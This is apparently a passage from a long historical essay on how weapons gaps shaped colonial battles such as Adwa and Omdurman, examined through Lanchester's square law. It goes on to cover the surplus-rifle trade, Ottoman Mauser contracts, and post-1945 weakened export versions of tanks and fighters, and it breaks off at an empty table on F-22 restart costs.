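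Five months earlier, at the Atbara river, Kitchener's army had attacked an entrenched Mahdist camp instead of waiting behind its own defences. The defenders held their fire until the troops were within 300 yards. Churchill writes that about 400 of the attackers fell in the five minutes it took to cross the thorn fence and trenches, nearly as many as Kitchener's army lost in the whole battle of Omdurman. The Mahdist force at the Atbara was only about a third as large as the one at Omdurman.

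### Lanchester's square law

Around the time of the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple way to weigh numbers against quality. According to *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2005), he intended it for air combat and applied it to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar.

Let A be the number of soldiers in the colonial army and a the number of enemies each of them disables in a minute. Let B and b be the same quantities for the opposing army. In one minute the colonial army loses bB men and the opposing army loses aA.

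Now take the squares of the two numbers. When A falls by bB, A² falls by about 2A × bB. When B falls by aA, B² falls by about 2B × aA. Multiply the first result by a and the second by b, and both come to 2abAB. So aA² and bB² always fall by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant:

aA² − bB² = constant

The army with the larger product at the start will still have men when the other has none. Numbers are squared because a bigger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more men.

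Two armies are evenly matched when aA² = bB², where A and B are their sizes and a and b are the effectiveness of their weapons. A side outnumbered n to 1 therefore needs weapons n² times as effective to match its opponent, or four times as effective against an army twice its size. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) notes that winning takes more than four times the effectiveness, since at exactly four the two armies wear each other down to nothing.

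At Coatit, counting only the men with firearms, the odds were 12,000 to 3,883, or about 3.1 to 1, which squares to about 9.5. The table gives the same calculation for each battle. The last column shows how much more effective each colonial soldier must have been, given the losses, if the law held. It is the ratio of losses multiplied by the ratio of average numbers during the battle.

| Battle | Odds against the colonial army | Effectiveness needed to break even | Effectiveness implied by the losses |
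|---|---|---|---|
| Coatit (men with firearms) | 3.1 to 1 | 9.5 | 36 |
| Adwa (80,000 rifles against 14,519) | 5.5 to 1 | 30 | 15 |
| Omdurman (50,000 men against 25,800) | 1.9 to 1 | 3.8 | 85 |

The last column always agrees with who won because it is calculated from the result. The middle column is sensitive to small errors because squaring magnifies them. McLachlan puts the odds at Adwa between 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, so the break-even figure could be anywhere from 16 to 64. Kitchener probably had more riflemen than the Khalifa at Omdurman, so on a count of rifles alone he needed no advantage in quality.

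Rifles alone could not have supplied the 9.5 at Coatit. MacKay shows that, in this model, a mixed force fights at the average effectiveness of its members. Even on the generous assumption that each colonial soldier's rifle was as effective as two single-shot breech-loaders or ten muzzle-loaders, the colonial advantage would be about 3.3 if half of Mangasha's firearms were muzzle-loaders, and about 2.7 if a third were. Either figure would have left the Italian side well short of breaking even. The rest must have come from the artillery, the surprise at dawn, the steadiness of the ascari and the ground.

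### Where the model fails

The model fails badly at Adwa. If soldiers on both sides had been equally effective, the square law predicts that Menelik's 80,000 riflemen would have destroyed Baratieri's 14,519 and lost about 1,300 men. They lost at least nine times as many. In the table, each soldier on the Italian side is worth fifteen Ethiopians, but the two armies' rifles were too similar to explain that difference.

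The likelier reason is that most of Menelik's men could not fire at the same time. The square law assumes that every soldier can always shoot at the enemy, but Adwa was fought among steep ridges and narrow valleys. When only equal numbers can fight at any moment, aA − bB stays constant instead. This is Lanchester's linear law, which he applied to ancient hand-to-hand fighting. Under it, a side outnumbered n to 1 needs weapons only n times as effective to match its enemy, and the implied advantage in effectiveness is the ratio of losses. At Adwa that ratio is about 2.2, which is much more believable for trained infantry with artillery, many of them on the defensive.

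MacKay also describes a case like Omdurman, in which a small, much better-armed force faces a huge army that cannot use its full numbers. Each of the better-armed soldiers finds targets easily at first, and the larger army suffers heavy losses from the start. The linear law then describes at least the early part of the battle better than the square law, even though both sides are aiming. A Mahdist spearman 800 yards from the British line had no effect on the battle, but the square law includes him in the army's strength of 50,000.

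#### Separated brigades

The model does help to explain how much Baratieri's mistakes weakened his army. In MacKay's example, one army has twice the numbers and the other has weapons three times as good, and the larger army wins. If the larger army splits in half and the halves fight one after the other, it loses, and the smaller army keeps nearly 60 percent of its men. Splitting an army into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. Three Italian brigades, each meeting Menelik's whole army in turn, would have needed weapons about 90 times as effective as his, instead of the 30 times needed if they had fought together.

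The Italians separated in this way. Their three columns set out at nine in the evening, with a reserve behind, to occupy a line of hills before dawn. Baratieri's map put the name Kidane Meret on the wrong hill, and General Albertone's guides led his brigade of ascari to the real one, about four miles further on. Baratieri then told General Dabormida to support Albertone, but Dabormida drifted north and ended up about three miles away. He left a key ridge almost unguarded. The Ethiopians took it at about 10.30 and broke through the Italian centre.

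About 18,000 Ethiopians were closing around Albertone when Menelik sent in thousands more. Albertone's brigade collapsed in mid-morning, and in the early afternoon some 40,000 men turned on Dabormida, who did not know that his was the last Italian force still intact. The three battles partly overlapped, but only the Ethiopians could shift men between them.

#### Ground and surprise

Waktola, in *Challenging the Myth of Ethiopian Terrain Advantage* (2023), disputes the view of some writers that the landscape gave Ethiopia the victory. He argues that the Italians had occupied northern Ethiopia's strategic places before the battle, while some of Menelik's troops had walked up to 1,500 kilometres to get there. He blames the Italian defeat on timing and movement, including a march in which one brigade had to trail behind another. McLachlan's account supports him on one point, because the hills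 Baratieri had chosen would have favoured the defender if his brigades had reached them together.

The broken ground let the Ethiopians get close. Two ridges hid Dabormida's four leading companies from his main body, only a few hundred yards behind, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed the companies in 20 minutes. An ambush could defeat even a force with machine guns. The Italian column destroyed at Dogali in 1887 had two, but both soon jammed.

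#### Discipline, supply and artillery

A single number for effectiveness also combines the effects of the soldier and his weapon. Nearly all of Baratieri's men at Coatit were ascari, but over half at Adwa were Italians, many of them conscripts who had just landed. Some officers learned only at the last moment which troops they would command. The Italians fought after a night march, many on short rations, and suffered from thirst all day, while Empress Taytu had at least 10,000 women carrying water to the Ethiopians.

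Artillery also makes it harder to judge what the rifle gap was worth. When the Ethiopians besieged the Italian fort at Mekele in January 1896, their guns outranged the garrison's by about 700 yards, but their infantry assaults failed. The garrison surrendered because it had lost its water supply. At Omdurman, Mahdists running over rocky hills nearly cut off Kitchener's Camel Corps, whose camels were slower than men on that ground. A gunboat on the Nile stopped them with Maxims and quick-firing guns at short range.

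The model does poorly on better-documented battles too. MacKay reports that researchers who fitted such equations to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes got widely varying answers. He concludes that the equations are of little use for predicting a particular battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit to chance, which the equations leave out. The square law can still show how much a claim about better weapons has to explain.

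### Weapons or organisation

Historians disagree about how much Europe's better weapons explain its conquest of Africa. Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that steamboats, quinine against malaria, and breech-loaders followed by repeaters and machine guns made conquest cheap enough to be worth attempting.

In *Warfare in early modern Africa, c. 1450–c. 1850*, Reid accepts that firepower mattered and that few Africans could get breech-loaders in the 1860s, but he considers European organisation, especially communications and logistics, just as significant. He also argues that Europeans could not have partitioned the continent without African soldiers and expertise. A century of wars between African states had produced many uprooted, experienced fighters, whom European officers recruited.

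The make-up of the colonial armies supports Reid. Africans, counting Egyptians, made up about 96 percent of Baratieri's force at Coatit, 45 percent at Adwa and 68 percent of Kitchener's at Omdurman. Kitchener's gunboats support both sides of the argument because they were new technology and also part of a supply system the Khalifa could not match.

Disease is hard to count as an advantage for either side. Reid writes that malaria and African military strength stopped the Portuguese from advancing up the Zambezi in the sixteenth century. Quinine later removed part of that obstacle, so Headrick counts it among the tools of empire. Still, a large part of the European advantage had nothing to do with rifles.

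Politics determined what a battle led to. The London Review of Books stresses that Italy's government was divided and sent Baratieri confused orders, and that the Italian advance drove rival Ethiopian lords back to Menelik. Between late December 1895 and 10 March 1896 Italy landed more than 38,000 soldiers, most of them too late for Adwa. Italy had enough men to go on fighting, but its government fell on 10 March and the next one asked for peace. Menelik, short of food and wary of the large garrison in Eritrea, did not pursue the Italians.

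Adwa is strong evidence that a European army's weapons were not enough by themselves to win, though Omdurman is strong evidence that they made a considerable difference. Neither battle shows how much of the result was due to rifles, because the armies also differed in training, supply and command. Three battles are also weak evidence about whether Europeans would have conquered Africa if both sides had had equal weapons, since that depended on how many expeditions their governments were willing to pay for.

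Headrick's argument is strongest on casualties. Kitchener won at Omdurman with fewer than 50 of his men killed, a loss most governments could easily have defended. Italy lost thousands of men at Adwa and, according to McLachlan, gave up expanding its Eritrean colony for about 15 years.

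## Why the gap kept reopening, and which buyers escaped it

Rulers who bought surplus could get only rifles that European armies had stopped using. Samori caught up with the French in 1892 but fell behind again within months, when the French changed rifles. The timing was unlucky, but any buyer of surplus was bound to fall behind sooner or later. The Ottoman Empire, the Boer republics, Argentina and Japan mostly avoided this by buying new rifles from private factories or making their own.

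### The lag in a surplus rifle

A rifle's service life, S, runs from the year an army adopts it to the year the army begins to replace it. Storage, resale through dealers and shipping then add a delay, D, so the design is S + D years old when the rifle reaches its new owner.

| Rifle | Seller's service life (S) | Buyer, and date he had it | Delay (D) | Age on arrival (S + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
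| Snider | Britain, 1866–74: 8 years | Japan's imperial army, by 1877 | At most 3 | At most 11 |
| Snider | Britain, 1866–74: 8 years | Ethiopian army, by 1896 | At most 22 | At most 30 |
| Snider | New Zealand, 1868–90: 22 years | Pashtun fighters, by 1909 | At most 19 | At most 41 |
| Gras | France, 1874–86: 12 years | Samori's army, 1891–92 | 5–6 | 17–18 |
| Martini-Henry | Britain, 1874–88: 14 years | Ethiopian army, by 1896 | At most 8 | At most 22 |

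Nobody recorded when the first Snider or Martini-Henry reached Ethiopia. The table uses the date of Adwa, when Menelik's army certainly had both, so the true delays were probably shorter.

New Zealand's Sniders were slow to reach the Indian frontier mainly because the government kept them for seventeen years after it began to replace them, according to the dates in *New Zealand Arms to Afghanistan*. Dealers and smugglers then got them there in less than two years.

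This calculation applies only to surplus rifles. Dunn notes that some Egyptian troops on the Sudanese frontier had Sniders by 1872, two years before Britain began to replace the rifle. Samuel Baker, the Englishman who commanded them, credited breech-loaders with his victory at Masindi, in present-day Uganda, that June.

#### How each new model reopened the gap

A buyer who gets every British army rifle five years after Britain begins to replace it receives the muzzle-loading Enfield in 1871, the Snider in 1879 and the Martini-Henry in 1893. From 1879 he is one model behind. When Britain adopts the Lee-Metford in 1888, he falls two behind, although he has lost no rifles and his supplier is no slower. The Martini-Henry brings him back to one behind in 1893. He never gets closer than that, because an army does not sell the rifle it is using.

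If the army adopts a new model every S years, and D is shorter than S, the buyer spends D years of each cycle two models behind and the remaining S − D years one behind. On average he is

(2D + S − D) / S = 1 + D/S

models behind. With a delay of five years, that comes to 1.6 models if the army changes rifles every eight years, and about 1.4 if it changes every fourteen. The age of the rifles moves the other way. They are thirteen years old on arrival in the faster case and nineteen in the slower one. A buyer whose supplier rearmed often therefore got younger rifles but was further behind.

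The size of the gap depended partly on how much better each new model was. If rifles improve by g each year and an army rearms only when a new one is better by a fixed amount q, it rearms every q/g years. If its old rifles then spend D years in storage before they are sold, the buyer's rifles trail the army's by q + gD on average. The gD part comes from improvement during storage, and it shrinks towards zero as design slows. The q part remains for as long as the buyer relies on surplus.

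Rifle design changed more slowly and in smaller steps from the end of the century, so after about 1898 a surplus rifle could be very old and still be nearly as good as a new one. Germany adopted its Model 1898 Mauser, a five-shot bolt-action rifle firing smokeless cartridges, and according to Sportsman's Vintage Press' *Historical Forward*, the Mauser bolt-action remained the standard German arm through two world wars. The 1898 Mauser was stronger and safer than the German rifle of 1888, but both were five-shot, small-bore, smokeless bolt-actions. A soldier with the older one was at far less of a disadvantage than a man with a Gras facing a Lebel.

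### The Ottoman Mausers

In 1887 the Ottoman army's stock of ageing weapons consisted of 396,172 Sniders, 339,160 Martinis and 9,370 Winchesters, according to *Siyaset ve Ticaretin Gölgesinde Osmanlı Devleti'nde Silah İthalatı Örneği* (Başol and Şahin, 2022), a study based on Ottoman archives. Only the Winchesters, about one gun in eighty, were repeating rifles.

Paul Mauser, a gunmaker from Oberndorf in south-west Germany, reached Istanbul in November 1886 after failing to sell his rifle to Britain. The Paul Mauser Archive dates the resulting contract to 12 February 1887 and says it changed the company's history for ever. Smith's *Turkish Mauser Model 87* reports that the Ottomans ordered 500,000 rifles and 50,000 carbines, and that Mauser shared the order equally with the Berlin firm of Ludwig Loewe.

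The Ottomans' M1887 Mauser held eight cartridges in a tube under the barrel and fired a 9.5 mm bullet with black powder. It improved on the German army's own repeater and put the Ottomans ahead of Britain, whose infantry still had the single-shot Martini-Henry. But France was already issuing the Lebel, which used smokeless powder. *M1887 Turkish Mauser* (Doyon and Underkofler, 1999) calls the cartridge the high point of black-powder design and the rifle obsolete when the Ottomans adopted it.

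A buyer of surplus would have had to accept that. The Ottomans instead switched the rest of their order from the 1887 model to a new 7.65 mm smokeless rifle, closely based on the one Mauser had designed for Belgium in 1889.

#### The improvement clause

The Ottomans' contract with Mauser reportedly let them switch to newer rifles. According to valka.cz, a Czech military-history site, Mauser had to tell them about every new patent on its rifles, and they could have the improvement built into any guns not yet delivered. It says they could also switch to any new Mauser the German army adopted while the contract was running. A member of the Great War Forum's *Ottoman 1887 Mauser* discussion says they could switch to any newer model on the market.

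The promise about the German army cannot explain the switch, because an army commission, not Mauser, designed the rifle Germany adopted in 1888. Either the patent promise or the forum's version could explain it. Neither site quotes the contract, so its exact wording is uncertain.

The order almost certainly changed midway. According to a German press report of 1893, which a British officer translated and which survives in Qatar Digital Library's *تطوير القوة العسكرية لتركيا*, a file on Turkey's military development, the Ottomans had received 220,000 rifles of the old calibre. The Australian War Memorial's *Mauser Model 1890 Rifle* gives the order for the new model as 280,000, which brings the total to exactly the 500,000 of the original contract. The press report also says that 44,000 carbines from the 1887 order were still undelivered when the Ottomans signed a further contract for 156,000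 rifles, and that they took 44,000 more rifles in place of the carbines.

For the 1887 model, 220,000 is more likely than the 270,000 given in Bennett's *A Call for Arms! Supplying the Sultan's Army, 1916-1918* (2021). Başol and Şahin's documents show that about 216,000 rifles had reached the main Istanbul armoury by late February 1891, when shipments had fallen from the usual 1,350 guns to 800. The lower figure also fits Bennett's total of 900,000 Mausers supplied between 1886 and 1908. That total is the sum of 220,000 of the first model, 280,000 of the second, 200,000 from the orders of the early 1890s and the roughly 200,000 that Hear Myself Talk History's *Mauser M1903* gives for the last model.

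That last model was a version of Germany's 1898 rifle, so by the early 1900s the Ottomans were buying almost the same weapon that the German army used.

The clause could not help with guns already delivered. The Ottomans had 220,000 black-powder rifles, most of them less than three years old, that no longer matched the best in Europe. They kept them for decades, and British intelligence still counted 200,000 in a 1916 report. Buying new meant that the rifles had not already aged in the seller's army, but they still became outdated while the buyer used them.

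### Other buyers of new rifles, and Japan

Egypt bought directly from a factory nearly twenty years before the Ottomans' first Mauser order. Its ruler Ismail signed his first Remington contract in London in June 1869, when Britain's standard rifle was the Snider, but most Egyptian soldiers did not have the new rifle until 1875. Dunn estimates that Remington had delivered slightly under 250,000 guns by 1880. The contract also included machinery for making cartridges, and by 1882 the Cairo plant could produce 60,000 rounds a day. This helped Egypt avoid the kind of cartridge shortage that troubled Menelik and Samori. But some Egyptian soldiers still shot badly. One detachment fired 190 rounds at a target fifty yards away and hit it five times.

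The Boers, descendants of mainly Dutch settlers in southern Africa, governed two republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. After a private British force invaded the Transvaal at the end of 1895, its government ordered about 37,000 Mausers in 7 mm calibre from Germany, with 40 to 50 million cartridges. That is more than 1,000 rounds per rifle, compared with perhaps 100 to 150 for each breech-loader that Italy sent Menelik. The Orange Free State also bought Mausers, though many Boers kept Martini-Henrys as well.

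When war with Britain began in October 1899, the Boers' new rifle loaded faster than the British one. A Boer pushed five cartridges into his magazine at once from a metal clip, while a British soldier loaded his Lee-Metford or Lee-Enfield one round at a time. Britain adopted clip loading after the war. The Transvaal had also bought 37 mm automatic cannon from the British manufacturer Vickers before the British army had any in the field, and the army had to order some in a hurry.

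Argentina ordered 180,000 Mauser rifles and 30,000 carbines in 1891, in the same 7.65 mm calibre as the Ottoman and Belgian guns. These were as good as Germany's rifles and better than the single-shot weapons that many European reservists still had. Chile, which came close to war with Argentina more than once in the 1890s, adopted a 7 mm Mauser in 1895, and Brazil and Mexico bought similar rifles.

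Japan designed and made its own rifles. Its army had used imported ones, including Britain's retired Sniders, but in 1880 it adopted a single-shot breech-loader designed by Murata Tsuneyoshi, a Japanese officer, six years after France adopted the comparable Gras. Japan's first smokeless repeater followed in 1889, three years after France's Lebel, and its five-shot Arisaka in 1897, a year before Germany's Mauser 98. But Japan had not made enough repeaters for its whole army by the war with China in 1894–95, when most of its soldiers carried the single-shot Murata.

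| Buyer | Rifle | Quantity | Compared with European armies at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1869–80 | Remington, single-shot | Nearly 250,000 | Level |
| Ottoman Empire, from 1887 | Mauser, black-powder repeater | About 220,000 | Ahead of Britain, behind France |
| Ottoman Empire, from 1890 | Mauser, smokeless | 280,000 | Level |
| Argentina, from 1891 | Mauser, smokeless | 210,000 with carbines | Level |
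| Transvaal, 1896–99 | Mauser, smokeless | About 37,000 | Slightly ahead of Britain in loading |
| Japan, from 1897 | Arisaka, smokeless, home-made | Several hundred thousand by 1905 | Level |

### What set these buyers apart

Money mattered a great deal. According to a review of Naci Yorulmaz's book *Arming the Sultan*, the 1887 Mauser contract was worth nearly 37 million marks, or about 67 marks per rifle if that covered only the guns. An Ottoman document of 1888 implies a lower price of about 2.9 liras, or some 54 marks. New Zealand's old rifles sold in 1907 for about seven marks each, so a new Mauser cost eight to ten times as much. The 80,000 francs that Menelik's dealer Terzian spent on Gras rifles in 1892 would have bought only 1,000 to 1,200 Mausers.

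Few governments could pay such sums at once, so most needed credit. The Ottoman state struggled to pay even its own soldiers. It had agreed to pay 20 percent of the price in advance, and when it fell behind in 1888, the factory sent 1,300 rifles without bayonets and refused to send the complete ones until the money came. Egypt also fell behind on its payments. American diplomats began pressing Ismail in 1876 to pay Remington, but the company did not receive its final settlement of £65,000 until 1880. The Transvaal had less trouble because it taxed the richest goldfield in the world.

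Recognition as a sovereign state helped buyers escape the gap, but it only partly explains which ones did. Egypt was legally an Ottoman province when it bought its Remingtons, and Britain could veto most of the Transvaal's treaties. Ethiopia had joined the Brussels Act as a sovereign state but still fought at Adwa largely with rifles that European armies had retired. Independent European countries bought old weapons too. *Rulers, guns, and money* (Grant, 2007), a history of the arms trade before the First World War, covers the Balkans and Ethiopia in the same chapter, "Hand-me-down guns".

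Recognition mattered most inside the Brussels zone, where an African ruler could not lawfully import a modern rifle without it. The Transvaal, just south of the zone, had a railway to Delagoa Bay in Portuguese territory and could import tens of thousands of magazine rifles. Less than ten years earlier, British officials had to decide whether Khama, a short distance to the west, should have 8,000 guns of any kind. The Ottoman, Argentine and Japanese governments controlled their own ports, so no neighbour could stop a shipment there.

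#### Why the makers sold their newest rifles

A private maker had good reason to sell its best model. An army has to keep its newest rifles for its own soldiers, but a factory without orders has idle machines and workers to pay, a danger Remington had faced after the American Civil War. Mauser also had to break into an Ottoman market that American, British and French firms had dominated for years (Yorulmaz 2011, *Arms trade in the shadow of personal influence*). A buyer with several sellers to choose from could ask for a promise of later improvements, but Samori could not because he depended on a few merchants in Freetown.

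Historians disagree about how far governments directed these sales. Grant argues that arms firms followed their own interests and persuaded their governments that foreign sales brought prestige. Yorulmaz gives more weight to the German state, including Bismarck, Kaiser Wilhelm II and the officers who advised the Ottoman army. The most important of these officers, Colmar von der Goltz, saw the rifle a country bought in peacetime as a sign of which side it would join in a war. When the sultan was about to sign with a French firm in 1891, Germany put diplomatic pressure on him.

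The two accounts are compatible for the 1880s and 1890s, since the firm wanted the profit, the government wanted the influence, and neither gained by holding back the newest rifle. They imply different outcomes when those interests conflict, as they did in 1916. The Ottomans, now Germany's allies, asked for the Model 1898 rifle that German soldiers carried. Germany at first refused, because it was still rearming its own troops and replacing losses, and offered its withdrawn 1888 rifles instead. Bennett estimates that the Ottomans received about 220,000 of them over the next year and a half.

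Even a close ally and large customer therefore had to accept surplus once the seller's own army needed the factories' output. The loss was smaller than it would have been a generation earlier, because both German rifles were smokeless repeaters. Germany also agreed to let the Ottomans have any Model 1898 rifles the factories made beyond the 2,200 a day reserved for its own army. About 165,000 to 170,000 of these reached the Ottomans by 1918.

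Reliance on foreign factories also left the Ottomans less able to make their own rifles. The review of *Arming the Sultan* reports that the arsenal at Tophane, in Istanbul, made about a hundred Martini-Henrys a week in 1888 but ten a week in 1890, after the German orders. According to Aydın and Zorlu, the arsenal reported in 1915 that it could not make Mausers in quantity because it was still converting its workshops and had not yet set up some of the new benches from Europe. They add that by that October, some Ottoman soldiers at Gallipoli were fighting with single-shot Martinis, rebarrelled for the Mauser cartridge, against British troops whose rifles held ten rounds.

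## Weapons weakened for export since 1945

A government that sold surplus rifles had little control over how far behind its customers would be, because that depended on when its own army rearmed. After 1945 the two largest arms exporters, the Soviet Union and the United States, also sold weapons still in production for their own forces. To stay ahead of their customers, they sometimes built export versions that were deliberately worse than their own weapons. At other times they refused to sell their best model, or sold a good one but kept control of the software and spare parts it needed.

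Sellers weakened export versions of tanks and aircraft to serve their own interests. Liège dealers had also made guns worse for export by converting percussion muskets into flintlocks, but they did so because buyers on the Congo wanted flintlocks.

### The Soviet T-72

The T-72 was a Soviet tank of the 1970s with a 125 mm gun and an automatic loader. Most export T-72s were T-72Ms or T-72M1s, versions of the 1979 T-72A that Western observers nicknamed "monkey models". The reference page *T-72M* lists simpler armour, sights, fire control and ammunition. The Federation of American Scientists adds that export tanks lacked the Soviet tank's anti-radiation lining. Later export tanks did have laser rangefinders, which gave them a high chance of hitting targets up to 2,000 metres away.

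How much this mattered is disputed. *T-72 monkey models* (2015), a post on the armoured-vehicle blog Below the Turret Ring, argues that every export version except the T-72M had the same armour as the Soviet tank it came from. On this view, the main difference was age. The Soviet Union began making the T-72M1 in 1982, three years after the T-72A, and Poland and Czechoslovakia began making it in 1986, seven years after the T-72A. By comparison, the Gras design was 17 or 18 years old when the rifles reached Samori.

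The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because *T-72M* also concludes that all but the earliest export models performed much like the Soviet ones. Better ammunition was probably the easiest thing for the Soviet Union to withhold, since it could supply older shells without changing the tank. Menelik and Samori had faced a similar problem with cartridges.

Iraq's Republican Guard used export T-72s against American M1 Abrams tanks in the 1991 Gulf War. On 26 February, in the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry regiment destroyed dozens of Iraqi tanks in a few hours and lost very few vehicles. The Americans had thermal sights, which form an image from heat, so they could aim through blowing sand that hid them from the Iraqi gunners. The Soviet army's own T-72s had no thermal sights either, and Iraqi crews had much less training than American ones. The battle is therefore poor evidence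 of how much the export changes hurt Iraq, although better shells might have helped the few Iraqi crews who got close enough to hit an Abrams.

Some owners of T-72Ms later tried to catch up by upgrading them, and Slovakia developed its own version, the T-72M1 Moderna. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Slovakian T-72M1 Moderna turret*, the Russian factory that built the T-72 also developed an upgrade for export customers, with better armour, mobility, ammunition and fire control, using some parts from the newer T-90 tank. The seller could therefore charge for both the weaker tank and its upgrade. India was the first foreign customer for the T-90 itself, the tank the Russian army was using.

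### American fighters before the F-22

In 1977 President Carter offered allies a weaker F-16 fighter. According to Militarnyi's *Trump Fears Losing Allies*, it had the J79, an older engine from the F-4 Phantom, instead of the F100 that powered American F-16s. No country bought it, and the United States later sold the standard F-16 widely. Refusing the weaker fighter worked because Washington wanted these buyers as allies and other countries also sold fighters.

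Iran received top-of-the-line F-14s shortly before the 1979 revolution made it an enemy of the United States, which then cut off support. Iran still flew the jets throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s and kept some flying for decades, but it had to use scavenged, smuggled and home-made parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* (2008) quotes an American colonel, Matthew Molloy, who called this kind of control over support a "maintenance hedge". He also wrote that it had made Iran's F-14 a white elephant, which is too strong given how long Iran kept the jets flying.

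An exported fighter can also be better than the seller's own. According to the same article, the F-16s sold to the United Arab Emirates were far more advanced than any the US Air Force was flying in 2008. Like the Ottomans with their Mausers, the Emirates could pay for the newest model.

### The ban on exporting the F-22

No foreign government has been able to buy the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. In 1997 Representative David Obey proposed barring the government from spending money to approve or license its sale abroad (Congressional Record, 1997). He said the Air Force was about to spend $80 to $100 billion on the F-22 because, by its own account, the United States had sold about 1,700 F-16s and many F-15s to other countries. If the United States sold the F-22 too, he argued, Congress would have to pay for an "F-44" in ten years and an "F-88" ten years after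 that.

In the nineteenth century, countries exported weapons because they were rearming, but Obey argued that exports were now causing countries to rearm. The House agreed to his motion without objection, and Gertler (2013), in *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*, reports that Congress had renewed the ban on F-22 exports every year since. Critics suspected that Obey really wanted to end the F-22 programme, because foreign orders would have kept the factory open and lowered the price.

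The ban also stopped the Air Force from studying how to build a weaker F-22 for export, its top acquisition officer said in 2008. Such work might have cost a billion dollars, because the F-22 had not been designed for foreign sale. Congress later became more open to studies, but Lockheed Martin delivered the last F-22 in May 2012, before anyone had developed an export version.

Japan was the most eager potential buyer. It wanted 40 to 50 new fighters and preferred the F-22. According to *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, it was willing to pay for the changes. The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, reportedly recommended the F-35 instead, and Japan chose it in December 2011.

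The F-35 is also a stealth aircraft, and the US Air Force flies it too, so Japan and the United States are level if their aircraft are compared only by generation. But Gertler cites a press report that the F-22's radar reflection had to be 10 decibels lower than the F-35's, or a tenth as large. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's reflection, and the fourth root of ten is about 1.8. On those figures, a radar that could detect an F-22 at 20 kilometres would detect an F-35 at about 36.

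### Software and parts for the F-35

Buyers of the F-35 still depend on the United States after delivery. In RUSI's *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025), an expert at the British defence institute said that many customers depended on the aircraft's mission data files. These files help the F-35 recognise enemy radars and missiles, and the American military prepares most of them. The US government also controls the shared stock of spare parts. Israel is more independent than most buyers because it negotiated the right to add its own electronic systems and do its own heavy maintenance.

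The United States could weaken exported F-35s by withholding new data files and parts. The aircraft would keep flying for a while but get worse at recognising threats, and more of the fleet would be grounded each month. The United States would therefore have little need for a "kill switch", a hidden way to disable the aircraft remotely. Some critics feared in 2025 that the F-35 had one, but no public evidence supports this. Unlike an old rifle, which could fall behind only because somebody else had built a better one, an F-35 can fall behind because the US government stops supporting it.

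In March 2025, as President Trump quarrelled with allies over trade and defence, *NATO countries are having second thoughts about buying America's F-35* (Ma, 2025) named Canada and Portugal among the doubters. But no European company was selling a stealth fighter, so a country that gave up the F-35 to be more independent would have to accept an aircraft that was easier to detect.

### The F-47 and Trump's 10 percent

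On 21 March 2025 Trump announced the F-47, a new fighter Boeing would build for the US Air Force. He said certain allies might be able to buy it, perhaps in weaker versions. "We like to tone them down about 10 percent," he said, because "someday maybe they're not our allies", according to TVP World's *Trump offers to sell allies toned-down F-47 fighter jets*.

He didn't explain what the 10 percent would apply to, which matters a great deal. Under Lanchester's square law, a buyer whose aircraft were 10 percent less effective could make up for it with about 5 percent more of them. If instead enemy radars could detect the export version from 10 percent farther away, its radar reflection would have to be 46 percent larger. Some changes would also be easier to reverse, since restoring software costs less than reshaping an airframe.

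Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, thought the remark might lead some allies to delay ordering the aircraft, according to Forces News' *Trump branded a deal-maker not a seller amid claim of kill switch*. Two months later Trump reportedly offered Japan the F-47 in a phone call with its prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. Defence Industry Europe's *First export deal for F-47 fighter jet?* cites Japanese press reports that Trump promised him "the best". Japan was already developing a fighter with Britain and Italy, and the National Security Journal interprets the offer as an attempt to draw Japan away from that project.

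No F-47 export order is publicly known. Congress banned exports of the F-22 but has not done so for the F-47, which it has kept funding. Defense One (2026) reports that a spending bill in January 2026 added just over $500 million to the $2.6 billion already planned.

### Why buyers stay behind

Sellers can hold back a weapon only if buyers cannot easily make it themselves. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Countries that lack the money look for alternatives, such as an alliance, and fewer countries adopt an innovation that would force them to reorganise their armed forces.

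Buyers' money and training also mattered in the rifle trade. The Ottomans struggled to pay for their Mausers, and some Egyptian soldiers shot badly with good Remingtons. Similarly, Venezuela bought F-16s in 1982, but Molloy wrote that without a proper maintenance or training programme, the aircraft had only symbolic uses.

Horowitz's theory does less to explain why a rich, well-organised country cannot copy the weapons it wants. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote Horowitz as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, but argue that weapons have become too complex for that. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

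According to Gilli and Gilli, this complexity creates two obstacles. First, a copier needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and workers, which it can no longer borrow from civilian industry. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its stealth. Second, much of the necessary knowledge is in the habits and experience of thousands of engineers, so even a complete set of stolen plans leaves much of it out.

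China has had more trouble copying an advanced weapon than Germany did before the First World War. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Hackers working for China took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including F-22 designs, and China spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2019 the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22, and its intended engine was not ready.

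China also had trouble copying an older aircraft that Russia had helped it build. In 2004 it broke a licensing agreement for the Russian Su-27 and produced its own version, the J-11. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27's. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an improved Russian version of the Su-27.

Even the United States might struggle to copy the F-22. Lockheed Martin stored more than 30,000 tools and filmed each step of assembly so that it could restart production. The estimates of what a restart would cost come from Gertler and from Gilli and Gilli:

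| Year | Who made the estimate | Cost of restarting F-22 production |
|---|---|---|
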